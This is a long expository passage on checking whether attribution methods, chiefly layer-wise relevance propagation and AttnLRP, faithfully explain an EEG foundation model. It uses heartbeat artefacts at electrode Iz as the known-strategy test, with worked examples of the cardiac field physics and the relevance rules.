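# Validating an explanation method on a task with a known decision strategy: heartbeat artefacts in EEG as a test case

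## What is being tested when an explanation method is validated?

An attribution method scores each element of a neural network's input for its part in the network's output. The elements are pixels in a photograph or single measurements in a medical recording. Engineers and clinicians use the scores to find out what a trained network relies on, for instance whether a diagnostic model responds to a sign of disease or to a quirk of the scanner. Validating an attribution method means checking that its scores are right about the network, but there is usually nothing to check them against. Although anyone with the weights can follow the network's arithmetic, doing so does not show which part of the input was decisive.

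One response is to choose a task for which the answer is fairly clear beforehand. Electroencephalography (EEG), the recording of brain activity from the scalp, offers such a task because the recording also picks up the heart's electric field, and a network can learn to detect heartbeats from that signal.

### Scalp recordings and the models that read them

An EEG cap holds electrodes against the scalp, often 64 of them in research, and an amplifier records the voltage at each one hundreds of times a second. These voltages, on the order of microvolts, arise when many pyramidal neurons, the large cells of the cortex, are active at the same time, so that their currents add up and spread through brain, skull and skin. Physiologists call this spread volume conduction. A voltage is a difference between two points, so an electrode's trace also depends on the reference, which may be another electrode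 or the average of all the electrodes.

Electrode names follow an international convention, the 10–20 system and its extensions. Letters give the region of the head, odd numbers mark the left side, even numbers the right, and "z" the midline. Cz is at the crown, halfway between the bridge of the nose and the bony bump at the back of the skull, and halfway between the ears. Fp1 is on the forehead, just left of the midline. T7 is on the left side, a little above the ear (older charts label it T3). Iz is on the bump at the back of the skull and is the lowest position in the standard layout.

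These names only indicate positions on the head. Because of volume conduction, one source reaches many electrodes and each electrode picks up many sources, including some outside the brain, such as the eyes, jaw muscles and heart. *Simultaneous EEG-fMRI*, a review of combined brain recordings, describes inferring sources from scalp voltages as an ill-posed problem, meaning that quite different arrangements of sources could have produced the same readings.

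For decades clinicians have read EEG traces by eye. A neurologist marks the discharges typical of epilepsy, for example, and a sleep technician scores the night in 30-second pieces (*What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?*, 2026). Such expert labels are scarce, which is why researchers build EEG foundation models, large networks that are first trained on many unlabelled recordings and then adapted to particular tasks with a smaller labelled set. In the usual form of pretraining, the network learns to fill in hidden parts of a recording. *From Clever Hans to Hypotheses* (Meyer zu Bexten, Scherf and colleagues, 2026) gives the amount of data as 2,500 hours of recordings for a model called LaBraM and more than 60,000 for a later one called REVE.

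EEG foundation models have become good enough to be worth explaining. *Benchmarking EEG Foundation Models at Scale* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compared 30 of them with 25 conventional models on 57 tasks, and the foundation models performed better on most tasks. Performance improved with more pretraining data, but not consistently with more parameters.

A benchmark score, though, doesn't show which cue the network used. In *An empirical comparison of deep learning explainability approaches for EEG*, Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal (2023) report that 60 to 70 per cent or more of studies that apply deep learning to EEG leave the artefacts in the data, so a network that seems to decode brain activity may be decoding eye movements. Their literature search of November 2021 found that few researchers had checked for this, with 33 papers using some method of model explanation, compared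 with 5,951 on EEG and neural networks overall.

### What an attribution method returns

Suppose the model is a function *f* and one input is a list of numbers *x* = (*x*₁, …, *x*_D). *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) defines an attribution for the prediction *f*(*x*) as a second list of the same length, *e* = (*e*₁, …, *e*_D), in which *e*_j is the estimated importance of *x*_j for that one prediction. Four seconds of EEG from 64 electrodes at 200 samples a second contain 51,200 voltages, so the method returns 51,200 scores. Because these are too many to inspect one by one, researchers add them up over time to get one number per electrode, or over electrodes to get one number per time point. They then use these sums to colour a drawing of the head or a time axis, which is called a relevance map.

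Some methods compute the scores by altering a piece of the input, running the network again and taking the change in output, *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* without that piece), as the importance of that piece. Others, such as layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), pass the output score backwards through the network, layer by layer, to the input. Each method involves choices that are not visible in the finished map.

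For example, suppose a toy model takes input from two electrodes, *a* and *b*, and outputs 2*a* + *b*. If *a* = 1 and *b* = 3, the output is 5. Compared with a flat recording (*a* = 0, *b* = 0), *a* contributes 2 and *b* contributes 3, so *b* looks more important. If *b* is normally 2 and the baseline is instead *a* = 0, *b* = 2, then *a* contributes 2 and *b* only 1. In both cases the scores add up exactly to the change in output (5 in the first, 3 in the second). Both sets of scores are correct, but they measure contributions relative to different baselines.

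Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, trace many of the disagreements between methods to such choices and conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions. The disagreements are large. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two methods' explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means both methods rank the inputs in the same order.

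A validation can test the conclusion that a user draws from an explanation map, such as "the model relied mostly on this electrode", which is either true or false of the model. It can hardly require the map to match a single correct one.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

A relevance map is faithful if it agrees with the strategy the trained model in fact relies on, and plausible if it agrees with what a human expert expects. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the two conflict. A network is trained to recognise tumours in X-ray images, but every training image with a tumour also has a small cross at the bottom, so the network learns to look for the cross. A map that highlights the cross is then faithful, though a radiologist will think it a bad map. The radiologist would prefer a map that outlines the tumour, but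 that map would misrepresent what the network relies on.

An explanation map can do harm when it is convincing but wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing explanation that does not reflect how the model reached it. They conclude from cases like this that human judgement should play no part in evaluating faithfulness. People cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it, because if they understood the model well enough to do so, they would not need the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg also reject comparing explanations with human-supplied answers, because such answers reflect human ideas of what the model *should* do.

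*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that a model's decision process is not directly observable, so researchers assess faithfulness indirectly, through proxies. These proxies rest on different assumptions, and their results vary with task and model. A popular proxy is to mask part of the input according to the explanation map and see how the output changes. Some versions can easily give good scores to maps that explain nothing. Domeniconi and colleagues tried such a map, with the value 0.5 at every pixel except two, and it scored about as well as maps from real methods on two published measures.

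Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that any method will be faithful in every case. An explanation compresses the model's computation and so loses some of it, and a critic can always find an input where the loss matters. They prefer to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, which might differ between models, tasks, or regions of the input. On that view, the result of a validation experiment applies to one model on one task, and extending it needs separate support.

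### Why a voltage trace is harder than a photograph

With a photograph, a viewer can at least name what the highlighted pixels show. If the map for "dog" highlights the leash, the viewer can paint out the leash and run the network again. By looking at the map, the viewer can judge only whether the explanation is plausible, but this gives them a specific hypothesis to test.

An EEG explanation map might highlight electrode T7 for a fifth of a second, where the signal may be the sum of a brain rhythm, muscle activity from a clenched jaw and mains hum. *Time series saliency maps* (2025) attributes the difference between such signals and photographs to how their sources overlap. In a photograph one object hides another, so a pixel belongs to only one of them. Every time point in a pulse recording mixes the heart's effect with interference, so one cannot tell from a high score there which of them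 the model used.

Some important features of EEG also can't be located at a single point in the data. One cycle of a ten-hertz rhythm lasts a tenth of a second, so no single voltage reading contains it. Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal point out that the relevant features may lie in timing, frequency or distribution over the scalp, that a feature's exact moment is hard to fix in a single trial, and that the signal is weak relative to the noise. Even a specialist would therefore find it hard to say what a correct map of a real recording should look like.

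Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues trained models to predict whether a person was feeling something pleasant or unpleasant. The explanation maps were consistent from one training run to the next. But of the electrodes they highlighted, only T7 matched earlier findings about such feelings, and most were close to the muscles of the face and neck. It was therefore impossible to tell from the maps whether the model was using brain activity or facial expressions.

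### Known-strategy tasks and the comparison with calibration

In a known-strategy task, an experimenter can predict before the test which part of the input a good model should rely on. This prediction is called the expected strategy. The explanation method passes if its relevance map highlights the predicted part.

Many such tasks are artificial. Domeniconi and colleagues pasted circles, squares and triangles onto busy picture-book backgrounds. They drew the backgrounds for every shape from the same pool, so that only the shape indicated the correct answer. Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal compared twelve explanation methods on simulated EEG containing features they had inserted. Heartbeat artefacts have the advantage of occurring in real recordings, with their usual noise.

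The reasoning resembles the calibration of an instrument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998) describes how a physicist checks that a new type of spectrometer reproduces the Balmer series, a known set of lines in the spectrum of hydrogen, before trusting its reading of an unknown substance. The same entry contains an even closer parallel. Chemists measuring the infrared spectra of organic molecules sometimes had to suspend the sample in oil, and they expected the oil's spectrum to appear on top of the sample's. When it did, they had more confidence in the rest of the measurement. A heartbeat in an EEG recording is rather like the oil, because it is an unwanted signal that is known to be present. According to the entry, no such check guarantees a correct result, and physicists use as many as they conveniently can.

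The comparison has an important weakness. Hydrogen emits the Balmer lines no matter how badly the spectrometer is built, and physicists have measured those lines by other means. There is no such independent measurement of a trained network's strategy. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues distinguish two things that researchers call ground truth: the features that determine the label in the data, and the features that influence the model's prediction. Knowledge of the heart gives the first, but an attribution method is supposed to recover the second, and the two may differ because a network can solve a task in a way its trainers did not think of.

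The same training can also produce different models. Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues fine-tuned LaBraM five times to tell left-hand from right-hand movements, real or imagined. Two of the models scored above 70 per cent on new people, and the other three did little better than guessing.

Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to human-supplied answers applies here. A prediction of what a good model should do is a human expectation, however well founded, and agreement with it shows only that an explanation is plausible. To treat that agreement as evidence of faithfulness, the experimenter also needs an argument that the model follows the expected strategy. Domeniconi and colleagues have one. Their models must have used the shapes, because the backgrounds carry no information about the shape and the models were right about 99 per cent of the time. Without such an argument, a failed test is also hard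 to interpret, since the method may be wrong or the model may have found another cue.

Calibration also requires the known sample to be an adequate stand-in for the unknown one. Physicists seldom dispute that it is, though early attempts to detect gravity waves were an exception. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics* describes that case as not at all typical.

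For the heartbeat test, Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues trained LaBraM to detect the R-peak, the sharp maximum of the electrocardiogram at each beat, from EEG alone. They expected the model to rely on Iz, the electrode nearest the heart, and the relevance map was concentrated there. The remaining questions are whether the model did rely on Iz, whether a defective method would have highlighted Iz anyway, and whether a correct map for heartbeats is any reason to trust a map for emotions or imagined movements.

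## What does a heartbeat do to scalp EEG, and what should a heartbeat detector rely on?

The expectation that a heartbeat detector will rely on Iz rests on the claim that the heart's electric field is strongest at the electrodes nearest the heart. Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues take this claim from *Cardiac Field Effects on the EEG* (Dirlich and colleagues, 1997), which researchers still cite for the basic facts about the cardiac field artefact. The claim is a reasonable rule of thumb, but it isn't enough to determine what a good detector should rely on, because the artefact reaches most of the scalp, its pattern changes within hundredths of a second, and the average reference, a routine processing step, alters which electrodes show it.

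### From the heart muscle to the scalp

Each heartbeat begins as a wave of electrical change that sweeps through the heart muscle and makes it contract. The muscle the wave has passed is at a different voltage from the muscle it hasn't reached, so current flows between them through the surrounding tissue. From far enough away, the heart looks like a dipole, a source of current and a sink side by side. Physiologists represent this dipole by an arrow called the heart vector, which points in the direction the current flows and is longer when the current is stronger.

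The electrocardiogram (ECG), recorded from the chest or limbs, traces how this arrow changes. A small bump, the P wave, appears while the electrical wave crosses the atria, the heart's upper chambers. The ventricles, which do most of the pumping, then produce the QRS complex, three quick deflections that together last about a tenth of a second in a healthy adult. The R-peak is the top of the tall middle deflection. The lower, slower T wave peaks roughly 300 milliseconds later, as the ventricles recover.

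Hakomäki (2013), in *ECG Artefacts in EEG Measurement*, a master's thesis from Tampere, gives the voltage that the heart produces between two electrodes as

*V* = |*L*| |*H*| cos *θ*

Here *H* is the heart vector, *L* is the lead vector, and *θ* is the angle between them. *L* depends on where the electrodes are, including their distance from the heart, and on how well the tissue conducts. If the two vectors are at right angles, the voltage is zero however close the electrodes are to the heart. The voltage changes sign when the angle exceeds 90°.

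The heart's electric field spreads through the body with no measurable delay, so the artefact on the scalp peaks together with the ECG. The narrow neck weakens the signal on its way up. In *Hearables*, von Rosenberg, Chanwimalueang and colleagues (2017) checked this account with a three-dimensional computer model of a body that gave blood, muscle, bone and lung different conductivities. They modelled the heart as a single dipole, which is enough because the head is far away compared with the heart's size. The predicted voltages on the head agreed well with recordings from six people.

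### What the average reference does to the artefact

The average reference subtracts the mean over all electrodes from each electrode at each instant. Steinfath, Azanova and colleagues (2026), in *Heartbeat‐Evoked Responses in M/EEG*, reviewed 132 studies of how the brain responds to heartbeats and found that the average reference was the most common, used in 57 of 127 EEG analyses. Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues used it too.

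Suppose, for example, that at the R-peak the heart raises the voltage at four electrodes, listed from nearest to most distant, by 8, 4, 2 and 2 microvolts. The mean is 4, so subtracting it leaves 4, 0, −2 and −2. The nearest electrode still has the largest artefact, at half its original size. The artefact is gone from the second electrode, although it was larger there than at the two distant electrodes, where it is now inverted.

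The amplifier's original reference doesn't affect this result. If the fourth electrode were the reference, the voltages would be 6, 2, 0 and 0, and subtracting their mean of 2 would again give 4, 0, −2 and −2. But the result does depend on which electrodes are averaged. Without the fourth, the mean of 8, 4 and 2 is about 4.7, and the values become 3.3, −0.7 and −2.7.

Because average-referenced values always add up to zero across the electrodes, a map of the artefact must have positive and negative regions with a line of zero between them, even if the heart raises the voltage everywhere. *The role of electroencephalography electrical reference in the assessment of functional brain–heart interplay* (Candia-Rivera, Catrambone and Valenza, 2021) compared five kinds of reference and recommended the average reference for studies of heart and brain because it gave consistent results across methods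 of analysis. That is a good reason to use it, but the resulting map doesn't directly show where the heart's field is strongest.

### Size

Hakomäki measured the heartbeat artefact in five people, using an average reference and averaging over many beats. At the R-peak, its mean absolute amplitude across 13 scalp electrodes was 2.1, 2.4, 3.4, 3.8 and 9.7 microvolts. A waking adult's ongoing EEG commonly varies by tens of microvolts, so a single beat is hard to see in most people.

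Averaging EEG across heartbeats brings the artefact out because most brain activity has no fixed relation to the heartbeat and tends to cancel. Over 100 beats, unrelated activity of 20 microvolts shrinks by a factor of √100, to 2 microvolts, while the artefact keeps its size. A detector that marks individual beats doesn't have this advantage. When von Rosenberg and colleagues ran an automatic detector on their head recordings, it misplaced some beats because the QRS complex stands out less on the head than at the usual ECG positions.

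When the brain's own signal is very weak, however, the heartbeat artefact can be mistaken for it. Hakomäki describes a patient with a ruptured aneurysm whose tests all indicated brain death. A monitor of anaesthetic depth still gave readings of up to 50, on a scale where 0 means no electrical activity in the cortex and 100 means normal activity. The doctors found that the monitor was sometimes treating the heart's signal as EEG.

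Steinfath and colleagues put the brain's response to a heartbeat at 0.5 to 2 microvolts. By Hakomäki's figures, the artefact in EEG would then be anything from about the same size to some twenty times larger. Woelk, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Model-based cardiac field artefact correction for OP-MEG*, a paper on wearable magnetic sensors, call the artefact several orders of magnitude larger than a typical brain response to a stimulus. Hakomäki's figures don't support this for EEG, and even Woelk and colleagues, when they simulated magnetic recordings, made the heart's signal only ten times as large as the signal they wanted to recover.

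### Pattern on the scalp

Woelk and colleagues report that Dirlich and colleagues found the artefact to be most prominent during the QRS complex and the T wave, with a distinctly asymmetrical pattern on the scalp. Hakomäki's maps illustrate the asymmetry at the R-peak. Four of the five people had the positive region towards the back of the head and the negative region towards the forehead, with the positive region leaning right in two of them and left in the other two. In the fifth, the left side of the head was positive and the right side negative.

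Hakomäki also found larger voltages on the ears and face than on the upper part of the head, which supports the rule that the artefact is larger closer to the heart. But the thesis has no measurement at Iz, and for three of the five people the scalp maps also left out O1 and O2, the two electrodes at the back of the head that sit somewhat higher than Iz.

The pattern also moves during the beat. In one person whom Hakomäki followed through the cardiac cycle, the positive region was on the forehead at the Q wave, passed the left ear, reached the back of the head at the R-peak and was back on the forehead by the S wave. The voltage at the back of the head thus changed sign twice within the QRS complex. In two people, the voltage at some electrodes on the line between the ears swung from one sign to the other, crossing zero at about the time of the R-peak. This could help to explain why the artefact's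 sharp deflection does not fall exactly at the R-peak in some published averages. Steinfath and colleagues describe this mismatch as unresolved and suggest that it may come from errors in locating the R-peak, side effects of processing, or the way the field spreads to differently placed electrodes.

It is less clear how much the pattern differs between people. Steinfath and colleagues, citing Dirlich, write that cardiac activity often has a relatively consistent pattern across participants, whereas Hakomäki stresses the differences. They can both be right if people share the tilt from back to front but differ in the lean to left or right, though five people are too few to establish that.

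The differences in size are clearer. Hakomäki's largest value, 9.7 microvolts, came from a person with a very short and thick neck, and the smallest from the person with the thinnest neck. *Concealed, Unobtrusive Ear-Centered EEG Acquisition* (2017), a paper on electrodes worn around the ear, reports recovering the heart's signal in roughly 50 to 60 per cent of recordings and suggests that people may differ in how strongly the heart's activity conducts to the head.

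Turning the head also changes the artefact. When three people turned their heads by about 45 degrees, Hakomäki found that the voltage changed by more than half at some electrodes and reversed its sign at a few. The largest percentage changes were at electrodes where the artefact was already small. Dirlich and colleagues found that the pattern shifts by at most 45 per cent of the angle of the head turn, which would be 27 degrees for a turn of 60. Woelk and colleagues attribute this to the tissues, which shape the electric potential much more than they shape the heart's magnetic field. The recordings in the heartbeat test come from people in a swivel chair who were looking around in virtual reality, so the artefact at a given electrode probably varied within a recording as well as between people.

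### Two other signals that follow the heartbeat

The heart also affects EEG in ways that do not depend on its electric field. With each beat the arteries swell and slightly move any electrode on or near them, which produces the pulse artefact. The brain also receives signals about the heartbeat, for instance from pressure sensors in the arteries, and its reaction is the heartbeat-evoked response. In *Heart cycle-related effects on event-related potentials, spectral power changes, and connectivity patterns* (2013), Kern, Aertsen and colleagues compiled the typical timing and location of all three effects from earlier EEG studies.

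| Signal | Cause | Time after the R-peak | Location in EEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiac field artefact | Electric field of the heart muscle | Sharp peak at 0 ms, then follows the ECG through the T wave | Most or all electrodes |
| Pulse artefact | Movement caused by pulsing blood vessels | Peak at about 200 ms | Electrodes near blood vessels |
| Heartbeat-evoked response | Brain activity in reaction to the beat | Between about 200 and 650 ms | Frontal, central and parietal electrodes |

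The delays arise because a pressure wave takes time to travel from the heart to the scalp, and the nerves and brain need time to respond. Steinfath and colleagues conclude that a deflection at the R-peak comes too early to be a neural reaction to it and is therefore likely to be the artefact.

Kern and colleagues looked for the three signals in recordings from electrodes placed directly on the brains of epilepsy patients, with about 2,300 to 7,300 heartbeats per patient. They found sharp deflections at the R-peak, which they identify as the cardiac field artefact, so the skull does not appear to block the heart's electrical field. They also found slower waves at the pulse rate and a two-phase response in the part of the cortex that handles bodily sensation. This response probably came from the neurons there.

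The signals are harder to separate later in the beat. At 200 to 300 milliseconds after the R-peak, the T wave, the pulse artefact and the start of the brain's response can all be present. Researchers who want only the brain's response often subtract the heart's contribution using independent component analysis, or analyse only a period when the heart's field is weak. A common choice, which goes back to Dirlich, is 455 to 595 milliseconds.

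For testing a relevance map, by contrast, the most useful moment is the R-peak, because a heartbeat-locked signal at that instant has only one likely source, the heart's electrical field. If a map highlighted an electrode 250 milliseconds later, the timing alone would not show whether the model was using that field, electrode movement or brain activity.

### The prediction

The timing is the most certain part of the prediction. When the model reports an R-peak, relevance should be high during the QRS complex, within about 50 milliseconds on either side of the peak. Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues labelled a 20-millisecond window around each R-peak as a beat, which is four samples at their rate of 200 per second. Their recordings had been filtered to keep frequencies from 0.1 to 45 hertz. This rounds off the peak a little but should leave most of the artefact, since Woelk and colleagues describe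 the artefact as matching the ECG most closely at frequencies up to 30 hertz.

The rest of the recording may also receive relevance. The model's input is four seconds of EEG, which contains four or five beats at a resting pulse. The T wave follows the R-peak at a fairly steady interval, and the timing of neighbouring beats narrows down when another is due. A good detector could use both, especially when the artefact of a single beat is weak. If it does, a correct map would highlight them.

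The polarity is less certain. With the average reference, the voltage should usually be positive at the back of the head and negative at the forehead for the few milliseconds around the R-peak. This holds for most people in a small sample, with at least one exception. Whether the relevance scores should have the same signs as the voltage depends on how the attribution method works.

Based on the physics, the artefact should be strongest at electrodes low on the back and sides of the head, fade to almost nothing along a band further up, and reappear with opposite polarity towards the forehead. Iz is a sensible guess for the maximum because it is the lowest electrode at the back and lies on the midline, where it should matter less whether a person's artefact leans to the left or the right. But if the artefact leans strongly to one side, an electrode near the ear on that side might well pick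 up more of it.

A detector also needs a heartbeat artefact that is large relative to the noise at the same electrode. Neck muscles attach to the skull close to Iz and add noise there when they tense. A somewhat weaker artefact at a quieter electrode could be just as useful, and combining several electrodes could be better than using any one of them.

The prediction that a good detector should rely only on Iz is therefore the weakest part, and the average reference weakens it further. In the invented example, the first electrode's 4 microvolts are the negative of the sum of the other three (0 − 2 − 2), and the same relation holds at every instant in a real recording. If the model receives all the electrodes that went into the average, the others together contain the complete trace of Iz. The map in the heartbeat test, with its relevance concentrated at Iz, fits one good way of detecting heartbeats,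 but a model could do equally well without using Iz.

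## How does layer-wise relevance propagation turn a decision into a map of electrodes?

A good heartbeat detector could do without the electrode Iz, so knowing about the heart is not enough to tell what a particular trained network does with it. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) uses the network's own calculations. Starting at the output, it works backward and divides the score at each layer among the values in the layer below, until each share belongs to one electrode's voltage at one moment. These final shares are the relevance scores.

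*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) traces layer-wise relevance propagation to 2015 work on convolutional networks, which slide small filters along an image or signal. Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues credit the first use of the method on EEG to a group who explained a two-layer network in 2016.

Layer-wise relevance propagation normally divides up a logit, the raw score that a network produces before any conversion into a probability. In the heartbeat test, the model produces one logit for each of the 800 time points in its four-second input, with positive values meaning "beat" and negative values meaning "no beat".

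### The basic rule

Most of a network consists of units that add up weighted inputs. If unit *j* multiplies each input *x*ᵢ by a weight *w*ᵢⱼ and adds a constant *b*ⱼ, called the bias, its sum is

*z*ⱼ = Σᵢ *x*ᵢ*w*ᵢⱼ + *b*ⱼ

The product *x*ᵢ*w*ᵢⱼ is the contribution of input *i*. LRP divides the unit's relevance *R*ⱼ in proportion to these contributions, and then adds up what each input receives from all the units it feeds:

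*R*ᵢ = Σⱼ [*x*ᵢ*w*ᵢⱼ / (*z*ⱼ + *ε* sign(*z*ⱼ))] *R*ⱼ

This is the epsilon rule, in which the small positive number *ε* keeps the denominator away from zero. After adding up its inputs, a unit usually applies an activation function, such as one that replaces negative sums with zero. This function has one input and one output, so the relevance passes through it unchanged.

Suppose two electrodes read *x*₁ = 2 and *x*₂ = 1. They feed two hidden units, which have no biases and replace negative sums with zero:

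*h*₁ = *x*₁ + 2*x*₂ = 4

*h*₂ = *x*₁ − *x*₂ = 1

The output is 2*h*₁ − *h*₂ = 8 − 1 = 7.

Going backwards with *ε* = 0, the output's 7 splits into 8 for *h*₁ and −1 for *h*₂. Each electrode contributed 2 to the sum of 4 at *h*₁, so each receives half of the 8. At *h*₂ the contributions were 2 and −1, and their sum was 1. The first electrode therefore receives 2 × (−1) = −2 and the second receives −1 × (−1) = 1. The totals are

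*R*₁ = 4 − 2 = 2

*R*₂ = 4 + 1 = 5

and 2 + 5 gives back the output, 7.

The second electrode has the lower voltage but the higher relevance, partly because it lowers *h*₂, which counts against a beat. A negative voltage can also have positive relevance if its weight is negative, so the signs on a relevance map may differ from those of the voltages. At the R-peak, the average-referenced artefact is usually negative at the forehead, but the electrodes there could still count in favour of a beat, like those at the back of the head.

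### Conservation, and where it fails

The scores add up to the output because the rule only divides the relevance it receives, so the total is the same in every layer. Researchers call this property conservation. It gives the scores a meaningful scale, since each one is a portion of the output.

Conservation fails when something other than an input receives part of the relevance. If *h*₁ in the small network had a bias of 1, it would equal 5, the output would be 9 and the relevance of *h*₁ would be 10. Each electrode would still receive 4 from *h*₁, and the bias would receive the other 2. The electrodes would end up with 2 and 5, as before, and their total of 7 would be 2 less than the output. Counting the bias as an extra input makes the total match the output, but the bias's share still doesn't appear on the map.

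The stabilising term *ε* also absorbs some relevance. With *ε* = 1, the denominator at *h*₂ would be 2 instead of 1, and half of that unit's relevance would be lost. With *ε* at one millionth, a common setting, the loss is negligible unless the sum is close to zero. Arras and colleagues mention a useful check on LRP software, which is to set all biases to zero and see whether the scores add up to the logit, as they should.

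### The gamma and w-squared rules

Large positive and negative contributions to a unit often nearly cancel, and the epsilon rule then assigns the inputs large relevance scores of opposite sign. If two inputs contribute 10 and −9, which sum to 1, and the unit's relevance is 1, the inputs receive scores of 10 and −9. Over many layers, such scores can make the map very noisy.

The gamma rule gives extra weight to the contributions that agree with the sign of the sum. Writing *c*ᵢⱼ for the contribution *x*ᵢ*w*ᵢⱼ, and *c*⁺ for a contribution with negative values set to zero, the rule for a positive sum is

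*R*ᵢ = Σⱼ [(*c*ᵢⱼ + *γ* *c*ᵢⱼ⁺) / (*z*ⱼ + *γ* Σₖ *c*ₖⱼ⁺)] *R*ⱼ

When the sum is negative, the negative contributions get the extra weight. With *γ* = 0.25, the inputs that received 10 and −9 now receive about 3.6 and −2.6. A larger *γ* reduces the influence of the opposing contributions.

The w-squared rule is for the first layer, when the inputs are real numbers without fixed limits:

*R*ᵢ = Σⱼ [*w*ᵢⱼ² / Σₖ *w*ₖⱼ²] *R*ⱼ

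It uses only the weights, so even an input of exactly zero can receive relevance. This makes sense for EEG, because a reading of zero microvolts depends on the reference and the filtering and doesn't mean that the electrode picked up no information.

In the small network, each rule can divide the relevance of the hidden units between the electrodes.

| Rule between electrodes and hidden units | Electrode 1 | Electrode 2 | Sum |
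|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon (*ε* = 0) | 2.00 | 5.00 | 7 |
| Gamma (*γ* = 0.25) | 2.33 | 4.67 | 7 |
| w-squared | 1.10 | 5.90 | 7 |

Every row adds up to 7, so conservation is no reason to prefer one rule to another. Electrode 2 scores highest under every rule, but its score ranges from twice that of electrode 1 to more than five times as much. How concentrated a map looks therefore depends partly on the rule.

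### Why attention needs rules of its own

LaBraM, the EEG model in the heartbeat test, is a Transformer. It turns each second of each electrode's signal into a vector, a list of numbers, and attention layers then mix information between these pieces. For every piece, an attention layer computes three vectors, called the query, the key and the value. It compares the query of one piece with the keys of all pieces, which gives a raw score for each pair. The softmax function turns the raw scores *x*ᵢ into positive weights that add up to 1:

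*s*ᵢ = exp(*x*ᵢ) / Σₖ exp(*x*ₖ)

The layer's output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its attention weight.

In that last step both factors depend on the input, but the epsilon rule is meant for products in which one factor is fixed. Suppose an attention weight of 0.5 multiplies a value of 6, and the product, 3, has a relevance of 3. Under the epsilon rule, treating the value as fixed gives all 3 to the attention weight, and treating the attention weight as fixed gives all 3 to the value. Doing both assigns a total relevance of 6, and Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) prove in *AttnLRP* that this doubling is general.

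The softmax causes a different difficulty. When all *N* of its inputs are zero, each output is still 1/*N*, so part of the output cannot be attributed to any input.

*XAI for Transformers* (2022) avoids both problems by treating the attention weights as constants. All the relevance then flows through the values, and the totals are preserved. But the map leaves out whatever made the network attend to one piece rather than another. For example, a heartbeat detector might use one clear beat to locate the next, and the map would not show that contribution.

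AttnLRP, the method of Achtibat and colleagues, sends relevance through the attention weights as well. It divides the relevance of a product equally between the two factors, which makes 1.5 each in the example. For the softmax it uses

*R*ᵢ = *x*ᵢ(*R*ᵢ′ − *s*ᵢ Σⱼ *R*ⱼ′)

where *R*′ is the relevance that arrives at the softmax outputs. The formula comes from replacing the softmax by a straight-line approximation at the actual input. Whatever the slope of the line does not account for goes to a bias.

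With raw scores of 1 and 0, for example, the softmax outputs are about 0.73 and 0.27. If a relevance of 2 arrives at the first output and none at the second, the first raw score receives 1 × (2 − 0.73 × 2), or about 0.54. The second receives nothing, so the remaining 1.46 never reaches the map.

AttnLRP is therefore designed not to conserve relevance at the softmax, and forcing conservation there can do more damage. When Achtibat and colleagues spread the missing relevance evenly over the softmax inputs of a language model, the scores grew to around 10¹⁵ in either direction, compared with at most about 4 for AttnLRP. The scores grow this large because an input of zero can then receive relevance, and the next rule divides by that zero, or by a tiny *ε* in its place.

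Transformers also contain normalisation layers, which divide their inputs by a measure of their size, such as the standard deviation. A linear approximation at the actual input would assign more than 99 per cent of the relevance to the bias. AttnLRP therefore treats the divisor as a constant, as *XAI for Transformers* had done.

*Revisiting LRP* points out that existing versions of LRP also leave out the relevance of positional encodings, the numbers a transformer adds to each piece of the input to mark where it belongs. In LaBraM, these encodings mark the electrode and the time. If the model relied partly on the fact that a piece came from electrode Iz, and not only on the voltages in it, a map of the voltages' relevance would omit that part.

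### LRP as a modified gradient

An older attribution method, gradient × input, multiplies the slope of the output with respect to each input by that input's value. In the small network, where the readings are *x*₁ = 2 and *x*₂ = 1, the slopes are 1 and 5. The products are 2 and 5, exactly the scores from the epsilon rule.

For weighted sums this is no coincidence. If the relevance of each unit equals its value times its slope, *R*ⱼ = *z*ⱼ*g*ⱼ, then the epsilon rule with *ε* = 0 gives

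*R*ᵢ = Σⱼ (*x*ᵢ*w*ᵢⱼ / *z*ⱼ) *z*ⱼ*g*ⱼ = *x*ᵢ Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ*g*ⱼ

The last sum is the slope with respect to *x*ᵢ, by the chain rule. The division by *z*ⱼ has dropped out, so *ε* is no longer needed.

LRP and plain gradient × input differ at the non-linear steps. GELU, an activation function common in Transformers, turns an input of −1 into about −0.16, and its slope there is about −0.08. If the output has a relevance of −0.16, LRP passes −0.16 back to the input. Plain gradient × input gives −1 × (−0.08) = 0.08, which is half the size and has the opposite sign. Replacing the true slope with the ratio of output to input, −0.16 / −1 = 0.16, recovers the LRP score, since −1 × 0.16 = −0.16.

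Arras and colleagues prove that changes of this kind reproduce all the rules that LRP and AttnLRP use in Transformers. The software runs the network as usual but treats certain quantities as constants when it computes the slopes: the ratio at an activation function, the divisor in a normalisation layer, and half of each product in an attention layer. The softmax needs no change because AttnLRP's rule for it is already gradient × input. An ordinary gradient computation then yields the relevance scores. In their tests, this ran about 1.5 to 2 times as fast as applying the AttnLRP rules explicitly.

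Plain gradient × input also lacks conservation, so the size of its scores can vary greatly between recordings. Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues computed such scores for comparison and rescaled each recording's scores before adding them up, so that a few recordings would not dominate the result.

### The settings for LaBraM

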